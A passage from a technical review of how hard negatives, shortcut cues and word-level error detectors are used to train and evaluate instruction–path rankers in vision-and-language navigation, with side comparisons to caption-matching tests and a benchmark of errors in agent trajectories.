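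The left/right test may be easier than it looks. An instruction with two of these words has only three wrong versions, so a set of ten would have to repeat them. A model guessing among the four distinct texts would be right 25% of the time, so the scores of 45% and 50% would be less impressive.

Airbert improves more on errors that resemble its training negatives. Shuffling captions within a made-up instruction puts the names of rooms and objects in the wrong places, much as swapping nouns does. On swapped nouns, Airbert gains 8.8 points in new houses and 13.2 in familiar ones. On left and right, it gains 4.5 points in new houses and 1.1 in familiar ones. It is unlikely to have learned directions from the listings, because the turns in the made-up instructions come from R2R templates and are unrelated to the photographs.

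The nouns may also reveal which text was altered, since "exit the sofa" is wrong in any house. Airbert was trained on many more descriptions of homes than VLN-BERT, which could help it detect such errors. A blind baseline given only the eleven texts would distinguish this shortcut from a better comparison of the text with the path.

Two further examples suggest how VLN-BERT goes wrong. In one, it focuses on the stairs in the last step and goes upstairs by mistake, while Airbert also uses the lounge chairs and a cabinet on the way. In the other, VLN-BERT stops at the wrong stairs, while Airbert uses the hallway and wooden doors to find the right ones. In both examples, the last landmark matches more than one place. They are consistent with the idea that shuffling teaches a model to use intermediate landmarks, but Guhur and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

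*Learning Vision-and-Language Navigation from YouTube Videos* (2023) replaced the listings with 4,078 house-tour videos, which show rooms in their real order. The made-up instructions for its ranker, Lily, also include actions that a separate model inferred from the video. Using these instead of random action words raised success in new houses from 65.0% to 66.1%.

Lily then learns trajectory judgment, the task of telling real tours from shuffled ones and from tours with frames of other houses inserted. The label does not depend on the instruction. The task is meant to teach the cue that looked like a shortcut in the 2019 discriminator, on the grounds that an agent should learn how houses are laid out.

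Trajectory judgment added 0.6 points in new houses, or 14 instructions. Huang and colleagues' similar next-scene task had added 7.2 points of AUC, but on a test with many jumps. Beam-search candidates follow the edges of the graph, so they contain no jumps that a model could use to rank them. The two results use different measures, but the contrast would be expected if jump detection produced part of the earlier gain.

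### Searching for the viewpoints that fool the ranker

*Fine-Grained Alignment in Vision-and-Language Navigation through Bayesian Optimization* counts beam-search failures, like shuffled paths, as too coarse. Its method, FGVLN, starts from the pretrained Lily and replaces only some of the viewpoints in a matched path. The search for which ones to replace works as follows:

1. Propose a mask, a row of zeros and ones with one entry per viewpoint. A one marks a viewpoint to replace.
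2. Put an image from elsewhere at the marked viewpoints and leave the instruction unchanged.
3. Add the altered path to the batch as a negative, and compute the ranking loss with a copy of the ranker. A high loss means that the copy finds the altered path hard to reject.
4. Use the result to propose another mask. The optimiser, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, favours masks that resemble the ones with the highest losses so far.
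5. After five rounds, keep the two best masks and train the ranker on the resulting negatives along with the usual ones.

The copy catches up with the ranker only at intervals, so that the search doesn't chase a model that changes at every update.

With full training, FGVLN raises success in new houses from 66.70% to 67.69%. The paper reports this as a 1.48% improvement, which is the relative change. The absolute gain is one percentage point, or 23 instructions. Lily itself reaches 70.0% when its fine-tuning includes machine-written directions, which this comparison leaves out.

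The gains were larger in a set of smaller experiments on part of the data:

| Negatives added to Lily | Familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.21% | 51.38% |
| Two, random masks, images from another room | 60.61% | 50.11% |
| One, three rounds of search, images from the same room | 57.66% | 51.02% |
| One, three rounds, images from another room | 61.25% | 52.36% |
| Two, three rounds, images from another room | 63.48% | 53.14% |
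| Two, five rounds, images from another room | 61.98% | 56.45% |

Random masks did slightly worse than no extra negatives, while searched masks helped, which supports the idea that the choice of viewpoint matters. But a path of six viewpoints has 63 possible masks, and five rounds give an optimiser little data. Trying five random masks and keeping the two with the highest loss might work equally well. The random-mask model wasn't trained on the hardest of several masks, so the table can't show whether the Bayesian optimiser is necessary.

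The search is also inherently prone to selecting false negatives. Suppose a path has two viewpoints in the hallway and the instruction mentions neither. Replacing one of them leaves every clause satisfied, so a good ranker still gives the path a high score. Because the path is labelled as a negative, that score produces a high loss, so the search selects the mask and the ranker is trained to reject a path that fits the instruction.

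Taking the replacement from the same room makes this more likely, because the new image may show the same dining table from another angle. That could explain why same-room images gave no improvement in new houses and lowered performance by 2.6 points in familiar ones. The paper suggests that such negatives are too similar to the original to be informative, which is consistent with some of them still matching the instruction.

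Images from another room are more clearly wrong, but they can stand out even without the instruction, as when a bathroom appears between the hallway and the dining table. Learning to spot them would not help the ranker at test time, because the candidates contain no out-of-place images. The one-point improvement, if real, therefore probably comes from something else the ranker learned.

The paper also measures how far an altered path is from the original in the model's internal representation. With Lily, replacing a few viewpoints produces an average distance of 4.72, compared with 13.47 for a beam-search failure and 74.80 for a shuffled path. With FGVLN, the distance for replaced viewpoints rises to 7.64. This is a sensible way to show that small changes barely affect Lily's representation, but the distances vary widely. If the reported values of 95.79 and 47.35 are standard deviations over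 the 1,000 sampled pairs, the difference between 4.72 and 7.64 is smaller than its standard error. And a larger distance shows only that the representation is sensitive to the change, which would also be true if the model had learned to detect images that don't belong to the path.

### Hard samples for navigators

*Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* and *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) use hard samples to train a navigator, not a model that scores instruction–path pairs. But both methods need a way to tell which altered samples still count as good.

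The contrastive method, CITL, pulls the representation of a path towards those of similar paths and pushes it away from those of different ones. It takes other routes with the same start and end as the shortest path and classifies them by step count. A route with at most 1.2 times as many steps as the shortest path is a positive, and one with at least 1.4 times as many is a negative. If the shortest path has five steps, a six-step route is a positive and a seven-step route is a negative.

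This removes the endpoint as a cue but introduces length as one, since a model could separate similar routes from different ones by counting viewpoints. The division doesn't depend on the instruction, so a six-step route through the study counts as similar even if it misses the dining table, and a seven-step route that passes every landmark counts as different.

CITL's more general contribution is the way it selects and weights samples. It selects them by cosine similarity, with a margin of 0.25. If the least similar positive has a similarity of 0.6 to the path in question, CITL keeps negatives with similarities between 0.35 and 0.75. It drops those below as too easy to teach much and those above as probable false negatives. The negatives it keeps get more weight the more similar they are, so one at 0.7 gets a weight of 0.95 and one at 0.4 gets 0.65. Positives get more weight the less similar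 they are.

With the rest of the method unchanged, this selection raised SPL in new houses from 53.14% to 55.47%. It is an easy precaution against bad labels, but the upper limit on similarity doesn't distinguish mislabelled samples from excellent negatives. A path with a single wrong turn might have a similarity of 0.8, and CITL would discard it along with the false negatives. A model that is better at ignoring small differences would discard more of these useful negatives.

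Lin and colleagues alter the instruction while the navigator moves. At every step, a second network, called the attacker, replaces one word for an object or place with another such word from the same instruction. It chooses the swap by multiplying two scores, one for how important the original word is at the current location and one for how much damage the substitute would do. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when the navigator moves away from the goal or stops in the wrong place, and the navigator gets the opposite reward.

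The altered instruction is therefore not a negative. If the attacker changes "Stop by the fridge" to "Stop by the table", the navigator still earns its reward at the fridge. Zhao and colleagues would label the same instruction a mismatch. Both choices suit their purposes, since people often reached the goal despite a swapped landmark. But a discriminator trained like this navigator would learn to overlook wrong landmarks. Lin and colleagues partly offset this with a second task, in which the navigator must name the word the attacker changed.

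On R2R, the attack lowered the navigator's success rate in new houses surprisingly little, from 48.0% to 46.6%. People following the entity-swapped directions of Zhao and colleagues had lost about 24 points. The comparison is loose, because the attacker changes one word at a time and starts from the original text again at each step. Still, the navigator probably wasn't relying much on its most important landmark word if changing that word made so little difference.

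Success rose to 53.2% after adversarial training and a final stage on the original data. Most of that rise may have come from longer training, because the starting model had trained for 40,000 iterations and the last stage alone ran for 200,000. The final model succeeds 53% of the time in new houses, compared with 52% for EnvDrop, the navigator it builds on, and its SPL is the same.

A second dataset, in which the agent follows answers from a dialogue, gives better evidence for choosing words carefully. The starting navigator got 3.88 metres closer to the goal on average. Adversarial training with randomly chosen words did not change this average, but training with the learned attacker raised it to 4.20 metres.

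### Success rate and the route

Most of these studies evaluate their negatives by navigation success, which reveals little about the cue a ranker uses. A ranker that always recognised the right stopping place but ignored the rest of the path would succeed on over 99% of VLN-BERT's candidate sets. One that checked every step would also do very well, because the right route usually leads to the right place, so a higher success rate could come from an improvement in either skill.

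A good success rate doesn't require negatives. The combined scores of a speaker and a follower, both trained on matched pairs, reach 67.9% on these candidates, compared with 68.7% for Airbert alone. Adding VLN-BERT to the speaker and follower raises the rate to 73.6%, while adding a second speaker raises it to only 70.6%, so VLN-BERT contributes information that the others lack. The figures don't show whether that information concerns the route or the destination.

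The failures are a little more informative. In new houses, 10.0% of VLN-BERT's chosen paths and 9.8% of Airbert's come within 3 metres of the goal but stop elsewhere. Paths that never come that close make up 30.8% of VLN-BERT's choices and 21.6% of Airbert's. Airbert's advantage therefore comes from choosing paths that reach the right part of the house, with no net improvement in choosing where to stop. Airbert may be making more use of the middle of the instruction, but it also trained on far more houses, and better recognition of unfamiliar rooms could produce the same pattern.

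R4R allows a better check because its reference routes are longer and less direct. CITL raised a navigator's success rate there from 41.2% to 44.4% in new houses, but agreement with the reference route (nDTW) rose only from 36.8% to 37.4%, and a score for route coverage stayed at 39.6%. The navigator reached the goal more often but followed the instructions hardly any better. A comparable test for rankers would offer several candidates that reach the same viewpoint by different routes, only one of which fits the instruction, so a ranker that checked only the endpoint would perform at chance.

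The rankers have lost most of their advantage as navigation methods. Lily succeeds 70.0% of the time in new houses on its own, and 79% of the time on the test set when combined with a speaker and a follower, compared with 86% for people. But it chooses among finished paths in a building the agent already knows, and exploring those candidates takes an average of 686 metres for a route of about 10 metres. RSI-Nav, from 2026, follows the instruction itself instead of picking from a list, and it succeeds 68.6% of the time on a more demanding test, with continuous movement in new buildings.

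A current agent could supply better candidates for a new ranker, but the endpoint label would then need replacing, because under that label even GPT-6 Astra's most roundabout successful runs would count as matches.

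## Detectors that must say which word or step is wrong

The rankers and discriminators described so far return one number per pair, so they can score a pair correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose someone describing the path from the bedroom to the fridge writes "Turn right out of the bedroom" by mistake, and a robot following the instruction ends up in a bathroom. A model can reject this pair by detecting that the last room has no fridge. But if it also has to name the wrong word, the same check would lead it to pick "fridge", when the actual mistake is "right", two sentences earlier.

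Guessing is also less likely to succeed when a detector must find the wrong word. If half the pairs are mismatched, a coin toss classifies a pair correctly half the time, but a random choice among an instruction's eight nouns and direction words finds the one false word only one time in eight. A single score for the whole pair can't identify the false word, because it is the same for all eight.

Requiring a model to locate the error doesn't block every shortcut. In an absurd phrase such as "exit the sofa", the odd word is also the wrong one, so the model can find it without checking the trajectory.

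### Judging one marked word at a time

In *Hallucination Detection for Grounded Instruction Generation*, Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023) look for hallucinations, which are words in a machine-written instruction that don't fit the path. They are a different group from the one behind the 2021 discriminator. Their model is a fine-tuned Airbert, the path ranker that learned from rental listings. It takes the path and the instruction, with two special markers around one direction word or noun, and scores that word.

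To make training errors, they edited human-written R2R instructions in four ways:

- They replaced a direction word with another from the same group, such as "down" with "up" or "first" with "third".
- They replaced a room with one from a list of almost 60, which includes "greenhouse" and "meditation room".
- They exchanged an object with another noun in the same instruction.
- They inserted a sentence from the same instruction or a different one, and counted every word in it as an error to remove.

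For the three replacement errors, each training pair has two versions of the text for the same path, with the same position marked. One version has the right word there and the other has a wrong one. The loss trains the model to score the right word higher. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé also add an error elsewhere in both versions with probability 0.5, so that the model can't treat any error in the text as evidence against the marked word. But the version with the wrong word still tends to contain one more error, so a model could rank most pairs correctly by counting errors and ignoring the marker. A stricter pair would keep the text the same and move the marker from a wrong word to a right one.

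They also edited machine-written instructions that had led at least 80% of a group of navigators to the goal. Machine phrasing therefore appears with both labels and is less useful as a cue. They made 325,346 training pairs in total.

The test uses actual errors from a speaker model, which wrote instructions for 75 paths through familiar houses. Two of the authors labelled 632 words by hand. The results are in F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged words that are false) and recall (the share of false words that the detector flags). The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages.

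| Word type | False words | Found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 55 | 31 | 43 | 48.1% |
| Room | 18 | 7 | 11 | 38.9% |
| Object | 19 | 6 | 6 | 38.7% |
| All | 92 | 44 | 60 | 44.9% |

The detector finds just under half of the false words, and more than half of the words it flags are correct. The comparison between word types is based on very few words. F1 also depends on how common errors are, so direction words may score higher partly because more of them are false.

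The reported random baseline of 16.6% makes the overall score look better than it is, since flagging every word would give 25.4%. A more informative baseline is a detector that identifies exactly which instructions contain an error but not where it is. In later work, the same authors found errors in 67.5% of 40 instructions from a similar speaker. If that share holds here, flagging every candidate word in the faulty instructions would give an F1 of about 35%. The fine-tuned Airbert does better, so it probably has some information about location that a score for the whole pair couldn't provide.

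Training on inserted errors therefore carried over to real ones, at least in part. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé give no score for new inserted errors, so it is unknown how much worse the detector does on real errors. The inserted direction errors resemble a common fault. In a small manual check of 15 instructions per system, *Semantic Map-based Generation of Navigation Instructions* (2024) also found that generators made things up most often when describing actions, for example by confusing left and right.

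Some of the success on direction words may come from the text alone. The speaker often repeats a sentence, as in "Walk into the hallway and turn left. Walk into the hallway and turn left." The second "left" is false, and a model can tell from the repetition. It can learn this cue from the inserted sentences, because some are copied from the same instruction, and the cue also works on the speaker's real output.

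Removing Airbert's pretraining lowers F1 by 8.4 points, and training the model to label each example separately, instead of comparing the two versions, lowers it by 4.9 points. The 2021 discriminator also did better on real instructions when its loss included a comparison, although that comparison also brought in ordinary mismatches.

### Swaps from the same house

Their next paper, *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors* (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé, 2024), extends the detector to whole phrases. The system, called HEAR, adds a second model that decides whether a false phrase needs replacing or removing, and uses both models to suggest corrections. GPT-3.5 now writes the direction errors, such as changing "walk out of the bedroom" to "walk around the bedroom".

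They also compared two ways of creating room errors and object errors. The standard version draws rooms from a fixed list and swaps objects within the instruction. The harder version replaces a room with another from the same house, and an object with something else seen along the route. If the bedroom-to-fridge path passes a sofa, "Walk past the dining table. Stop by the fridge" could become "Walk past the dining table. Stop by the sofa." A detector can then no longer find the error by checking whether the house has such a room or whether the object appears anywhere on the path.

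The harder errors raised F1 on the speaker's real mistakes from 63.4% to 64.8% on a development set and from 66.5% to 69.1% on the test set. This F1 averages the scores for false and correct phrases, so it isn't comparable with the 44.9% above. The test has only 625 phrases, and the paper reports one result per version, so the gain could be partly luck. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons of easier and harder edits on real generator errors.

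With the harder errors, the top three suggested corrections included the right one less often on the development set (75.0% against 88.4%) but more often on the test set (78.7% against 70.6%). Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé chose the standard version for their trial with people because it had the better average on the development set.

In that trial, 80 people followed machine-written instructions for 18 routes:

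| What people saw | Reached the goal | Average distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and a general warning | 68.9% | 6.6 m |
| The model's highlights | 75.6% | 4.7 m |
| The model's highlights and suggestions | 77.8% | 4.6 m |
| Highlights by the authors | 81.1% | 3.4 m |
| Highlights and corrections by the authors | 87.8% | 2.7 m |

The paper's "13% increase" in success is relative; the absolute gain is 8.9 points, and the 85% confidence intervals overlap. People could press a button to check whether they had arrived, and they pressed it more often with the full system (4.1 times per task, against 2.9), so some of the improvement may come from more searching. The results for the authors' own highlights and corrections indicate what better detection could add. People could learn only that something was wrong from an accurate score for the whole instruction, and they already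 learned that from the general warning.

### When the robot has followed the false word

In *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) study mistakes people might make when giving directions. They built their test from R2R instructions for new houses, in a version of the benchmark with continuous movement. A direction error replaces a word with its opposite. A room error replaces a room with one that is often next to it, such as "bedroom" with "bathroom", and an object error replaces an object with one often found in the same room, such as "chair" with "sofa". One further test set combines room and object errors, and another combines all three kinds. None of the errors adds or removes text.

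The detector compares a possibly faulty instruction with the observations of a navigator that follows it, BEVBert, whose weights are fixed. It doesn't receive the path that the instruction was meant to describe. If the instruction wrongly says "right" and the navigator turns right, the route matches that word, and the only evidence of the error is that later landmarks don't appear.

The detector combines the words and the views in a four-layer transformer, which produces a single summary vector. One output uses this vector to estimate whether the instruction contains an error, and another scores each word position as the possible location of the error. During training, every faulty instruction contains a direction error, a room error and an object error. The substituted room or object can be any on the lists, however implausible.

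The table compares this detector with a simpler check that uses CLIP, the image–caption model, to look for each named room and object among the views. The distances are the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) between the predicted and actual error. The last column, which is calculated rather than taken from the paper, gives the distance for always pointing to the middle of the instruction, assuming errors are equally likely anywhere in the text.

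| Inserted error | AUC, detector | AUC, CLIP check | Distance, detector | Distance, CLIP check | Distance, always the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 58% | 50% | 8.1 | 11.1 | 7.9 |
| Room | 80% | 57% | 7.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Object | 74% | 59% | 9.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Room and object | 91% | 64% | 7.3 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| All three | 94% | 63% | 6.1 | 8.7 | 8.6 |

The detector is far better at detecting errors than at locating them. When an instruction contains all three errors, its detection AUC is 94%, but its guesses at the location are about six tokens off in instructions of about 35 tokens. For single direction and object errors, it locates the error no better than always pointing to the middle of the instruction. Its average distance from the error is 7.7 tokens, compared with about 8.1 for always pointing to the middle, so most of its apparent precision requires no knowledge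 of the error. Taioli and colleagues instead compare the 7.7 tokens with the length of a typical clause and conclude that the detector can locate errors to within a clause.

The assumption behind the last column seems reasonable. If errors and guesses are both spread evenly across the instruction, random guesses should be off by a third of its length on average, and the paper's random baseline is close to that for every type.

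The low AUC for direction errors may partly result from the training data. Every faulty training instruction contained all three kinds of error, so the detector could learn to use the wrong room or object and ignore the wrong turn. The navigator probably also followed some of the false directions, so that its path matched the instruction. But direction errors lowered its success rate by only about 19% in relative terms, so many runs ended the same way as before. In some of those, the navigator must have gone the right way despite the false word, and its path then directly contradicted the instruction. The detector may miss this contradiction because it receives one image vector per viewpoint, and these vectors may preserve little about which way the navigator turned.

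The 94% is surprisingly high for a different reason. The navigator's reported success rates are only 52% to 58%, so it must often fail even with correct instructions. In those runs the route doesn't fit the text but the label is "no error", so a detector that only judged the fit would be penalised for flagging them. This detector may have learned to distinguish the navigator's mistakes from the speaker's, or it may rely on contradictions within the text. One of the paper's examples tells the robot to go into the bathroom and stop "near the bed", which is suspicious even without pictures.

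The study also applies the detector to human-written instructions without inserted errors, though it includes no errors made by instruction generators. The detector flagged 25 of the 1,839 original R2R instructions for new houses. Taioli and colleagues inspected those 25 and found that 8 were wrong. They also tested the detector on RxR, a dataset with longer instructions, using a different navigator and no further training. It flagged 118 of 3,669 episodes, and 10 of those 118 had a fault in the instruction, the goal position or the 3D model of the building.

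This is useful for checking a dataset, because reading 25 instructions is much less work than reading 1,839. But they didn't inspect a sample of the unflagged instructions, so this doesn't measure how well the detector finds real errors. They also didn't test whether the detector could locate the real errors it found.

### Instructions aligned with parts of the path

Locating an error is easier to teach if the training data record which words describe which part of the path. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations*, generate such data automatically:

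1. They cut a path wherever the agent turns by more than 15 degrees. Consecutive straight moves form one part, and each turn forms its own.
2. An object detector picks a landmark in each part, looking only at the half of the panorama in the direction of travel.
3. A template combines the movement and the landmark in a simple instruction, for example to make a slight left turn and head for the left of a chair.
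4. A language model that also sees the panoramas rewrites it in the style of R2R.
5. CLIP chooses the noun in the new text that best matches the landmark, and the program joins the parts into a full instruction.

The resulting dataset, FCA-R2R, has 534,810 instructions for 178,270 paths. It contains about 2.5 million matches between a piece of text and a piece of path, compared with 166,740 in the hand-annotated Landmark-RxR. It also contains about 5.2 million matches between a noun and a landmark, compared with 150,183 in the hand-annotated GEL-R2R.

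Cui and colleagues use the data to train navigators, but the data could also help build controlled negatives for a discriminator. Suppose the annotations match "Turn left out of the bedroom" with A–B, "Walk past the dining table" with B–C and "Stop by the fridge" with C–D. A program could then change one part at a time, choosing the first, middle and last parts equally often. A model that checked only the last part would catch a third of these errors. The program could also record which words had become false, which would label the location of the error in each negative.

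The kind of error could vary independently of its position. One negative could keep the turn between B and C but lead past a sofa instead of the table, while another could keep the table and change the turn. An edit to the text could replace "dining table" with "fridge", which is on the path but in the wrong part, so a model would have to check where the fridge appears.

The annotations could also reduce false negatives, because the program could avoid replacing viewpoints that no clause describes. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé describe a case where a slight left turn looked like a straight walk, so changing "left" to "straight" there might not create a clear mismatch. The program could use the recorded angles to restrict direction edits to turns of more than 45 degrees, or to include smaller turns as harder cases.

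How well this worked would depend on the quality of the matches. The text in FCA-R2R comes from a generator that can make mistakes, so a pair labelled correct may already contain a false word. CLIP also picks the closest noun even when none of the nouns names the landmark. It would be sensible to build negatives from the smaller hand-annotated sets first, then test whether adding the much larger automatic set helps. Cui and colleagues' improvements in navigation don't show whether it would.

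A step-by-step check doesn't always need a learned detector. *InstruGen* extracts pairs such as "dining room, turn left" from a generated instruction, compares them with the true path and has the language model write a new instruction if any pair is wrong. The failed comparison identifies the step, and the method needs no negatives. But it needs reliable room labels and would miss mistakes about anything outside those pairs, such as an invented fish tank.

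### Faulty turns in agents that use tools

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to language models. Its trajectories are records of software agents handling a user's request, rather than navigation paths. Each record includes the agent's reasoning, its calls to tools such as search functions, and the results. A "turn" is one step in the exchange.

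For this benchmark, language models inserted one of three kinds of error into real records. In a planning error, the agent acts on a premise that nothing supports. In a tool-use error, it invents a tool or passes it the wrong input. In a perception error, it calls the right tool but misreads the result. Models being tested must say whether a trajectory contains an error and, if so, which turn was the first to go wrong. A separate part of the benchmark, HaluCheck, uses ordinary text with inserted factual errors, and models must point out the false words. The test set never includes both the original and the altered version of the same item, so a model can't compare the two.

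These are the results in English for four of the fourteen models:

| Model | Text, accuracy | Text, F1 for location | Agents, accuracy | Agents, right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 65.8% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 25.3% | 70.6% | 70.4% |

For text, models score much higher at detecting errors than at locating them. Part of this gap comes from how the two tasks are scored. In detection, a model gets about 50% accuracy by guessing and half a point for answering "uncertain", while guessing which words are false would score far lower. But the gap also ranges from 12 points for Gemini to 38 for Llama, though both are scored by the same rules.

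For agents, the scores for naming the right turn are mostly at least as high as the accuracies, but this doesn't mean that locating an error is as easy as detecting it. Accuracy counts false alarms on clean trajectories, while the score for the right turn covers only faulty trajectories and, judging by how the percentages round, only those the model had already flagged. If so, Gemini named the wrong turn in nearly a quarter of the faulty trajectories it flagged.

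The Chinese results are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an accuracy of 50.0% and names the right turn 50.1% of the time. We would expect these figures if it flagged every trajectory, faulty or clean, and then found the right turn in half of the faulty ones. In that case, a high detection rate for faulty trajectories would tell us very little, because the model would flag clean ones just as often.

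Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on 5,000 pairs of original and altered items. Both improved at detecting, locating and correcting the benchmark's own errors. On test sets from other sources, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent trajectories. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these sets contain different kinds of errors and more complex contexts.

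The same benchmark does seem useful for comparing models that haven't trained on it. Across the fourteen models, benchmark scores correlate strongly with how well the models detect naturally occurring errors. The two results are compatible because only the fine-tuned models could have learned traces of the editing.

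## Tests that hide the path, the instruction or some of its words

Most discriminators don't identify which word or step is wrong. One can find out which cue such a model uses by hiding part of its input and measuring how much the AUC falls.

| What to hide | What remains | AUC if that is enough | AUC if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The path alone | Close to the full model's | Lower; 50% if the path contains no clue |
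| The path | The instruction alone | Close to the full model's | Lower; 50% if the wording contains no clue |
| The middle viewpoints | Both ends of the path, and the instruction | Close to the full model's | Lower; 50% on partially reordered paths |
| Object words | Directions, verbs and the path | Close to the full model's | Lower than after masking as many random words |
| Direction words | Rooms, landmarks and the path | Close to the full model's | Lower than after masking as many random words |
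| Differences in length, by matching each negative to its positive | Everything except length | Close to the full model's | Lower; 50% if length was the only clue |

The top two rows are the blind baselines. Training a new model on the reduced input shows which shortcuts the data allow. If a path-only model reaches 80% on random walks, the walks contain a clue to the label, whether or not the full model uses it. Hiding part of the input only at test time shows what a trained model depends on. But that model's training included no blank paths, so part of any drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input.

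Some of these tests are uninformative on certain types of negative. A text-only model always scores 50% on path edits, because the positive and the negative have the same instruction. Masking every direction word makes a direction-swapped instruction identical to the original, so any model drops to 50% on those pairs. That mask is informative only on other negatives, such as substituted paths.

A score of 50% on both blind baselines also doesn't show that a model checks each step. When a negative is made by substituting another path, neither the path nor the instruction alone reveals the mismatch, but a model can usually detect it by checking only the endpoint. Hiding the middle viewpoints would show whether a model uses that shortcut. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues include such a test in their main results.

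### What a text-only model can find

A program that swaps nouns can produce "Turn left out of the dining table", which is suspicious even without a photograph. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such clues matter in tests for models that match images with captions. In these tests, a model must pick the right caption over altered versions, such as "The grass is eating the horse", which simple programs made by replacing, swapping or shuffling words.

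Hsieh and colleagues gave the captions, without the images, to two existing language models. One, called Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. On nine of the ten tasks, the better of the two beat all 17 versions of CLIP, which did receive the images. These are five of the tasks:

| Task | Better text-only model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words (CREPE) | 70.8% | 32.7% |
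| Swapped attributes (ARO) | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| Shuffled word order (ARO) | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| Replaced relations (VL-CheckList) | 85.7% | 77.0% |
| Replaced objects (VL-CheckList) | 82.5% | 87.9% |

The number of wrong captions differs between tasks, so only the comparison within each row means much.

The replacement test, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 pairs of captions. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical, and people removed any that still fitted the image. A program then scored both captions in each remaining pair for plausibility and grammar, and used the differences to balance the pairs. For example, if the right caption scored higher by certain amounts in 100 pairs and the wrong one scored higher by the same amounts in 40, the program kept 40 of each.

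Both text-only models score almost exactly 50% on SugarCrepe because the balancing guarantees that result. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset might still contain clues that these two models don't measure but another model could use.

They also checked whether training with hard negatives had really helped. Each row of the next table compares CLIP fine-tuned on ordinary captions with CLIP fine-tuned on the same captions plus hard negatives made by one kind of edit. The old-style test uses the same kind of edit as the training.

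| Edits in training | Old-style test | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Swapped words | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| Added "no" or "not" | 61.2% → 99.5% | 85.6% → 85.8% |

SugarCrepe has no negation edits, because the added word would reveal which caption is wrong, so the last row uses its nearest category, captions with an invented object or attribute. The smaller gain on replaced words may also reflect a higher starting score. That can't explain the result for swaps, where the model started well below the 99.5% that people score. The model probably learned something useful from swaps, but most of its 26-point gain on the old test disappeared once the wrong captions read naturally.

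A similar check on the 2021 navigation edits would take little compute, because training a text-only baseline requires no photographs. Zhao and colleagues give no such baseline in their main results. It would show how much of the 92.7% that one of their models reached on entity swaps depends on the path.

Balancing could help with wording edits but not with shuffled R2R paths. Every shuffled path contains a jump and no true path does, so a program that balanced jumps would have to discard every example. One remedy is to add jumps to the matched pairs by leaving out a hallway viewpoint that the instruction doesn't mention. A jump would then be weaker evidence of a mismatch, and a model would gain less from knowing which scenes usually follow one another, something the 2019 next-scene task may have taught it.

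### Harmless edits as a test and a repair

Plausible negatives can still share a style, particularly if one program writes them all. To counter this, Kamath and colleagues propose also training on edits that preserve the meaning, labelled as matches.

Their average scores show what can happen without such edits. DAC-LLM is the version of CLIP that had appeared to gain the most from training on mismatched edits. The last row is their own model, trained on both kinds of edit. All the scores are for captions with one word or phrase replaced.

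| Model | Original caption | Harmless edit | Mismatched edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 0.234 | 0.229 | 0.226 |
| DAC-LLM | 0.160 | 0.131 | 0.134 |
| Trained on both kinds of edit | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.220 |

On average, DAC-LLM scores harmless rewordings slightly lower than wrong captions. It also scores the original captions much lower than plain CLIP does, which would matter to anyone using a fixed cut-off to filter data.

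Kamath and colleagues also count how often a model ranks the wrong caption between the two correct ones. On replacements, this happened in 23.2% of cases for plain CLIP and 40.1% for DAC-LLM. They tested seven models from earlier work that were trained on hard negatives, each on both replacements and swaps. The rate rose in 10 of those 14 comparisons, although they write that such training makes this worse in almost all cases.

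For the repair, they gave each of 591,753 captions one mismatched edit and one harmless edit, which the language model Llama 2 wrote. The rate on replacements was 16.9%, compared with 21.0% without the harmless edits. The repair is far from complete. Both correct captions scored higher than the wrong one in 58.0% of replacement cases and 61.1% of swap cases, compared with 97% and 100% for people.

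When Kamath and colleagues gave the mismatched edits no weight in training, these two figures fell to 49.8% and 51.2%, which they explain by saying that such a model learns that edits never change the meaning. Training on harmless edits of one kind also did little for the other kind. A model trained only on replacements reached 55.6% on swaps, and one trained only on swaps reached 51.6% on replacements. A navigation discriminator would therefore probably need harmless versions of each type of edit, including the path edits.

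The same idea can test a discriminator without retraining it. For the path that ends at the fridge, one copy of the instruction changes "Stop by the fridge" to "Stop next to the fridge", and another changes it to "Stop by the sofa". If the discriminator mainly detects edits, both copies' scores should drop by about the same amount. If it compares the words with the photographs, only the sofa copy's score should drop much.

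Researchers were still looking for the causes of such failures in 2026, when the controlled analysis *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* cited both of these caption studies. Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuned language models, also from 2026, had a related weakness with errors from other sources.

### Rankers that barely react to "left" and "right"

For navigation, the most direct evidence comes from Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*. They masked or changed words in R2R instructions and gave them to three trained models. Two of the models, VLN-BERT and Airbert, rank finished paths and are therefore discriminators. Recurrent-VLN-BERT is an agent that chooses one step at a time. The figures are success rates in new houses:

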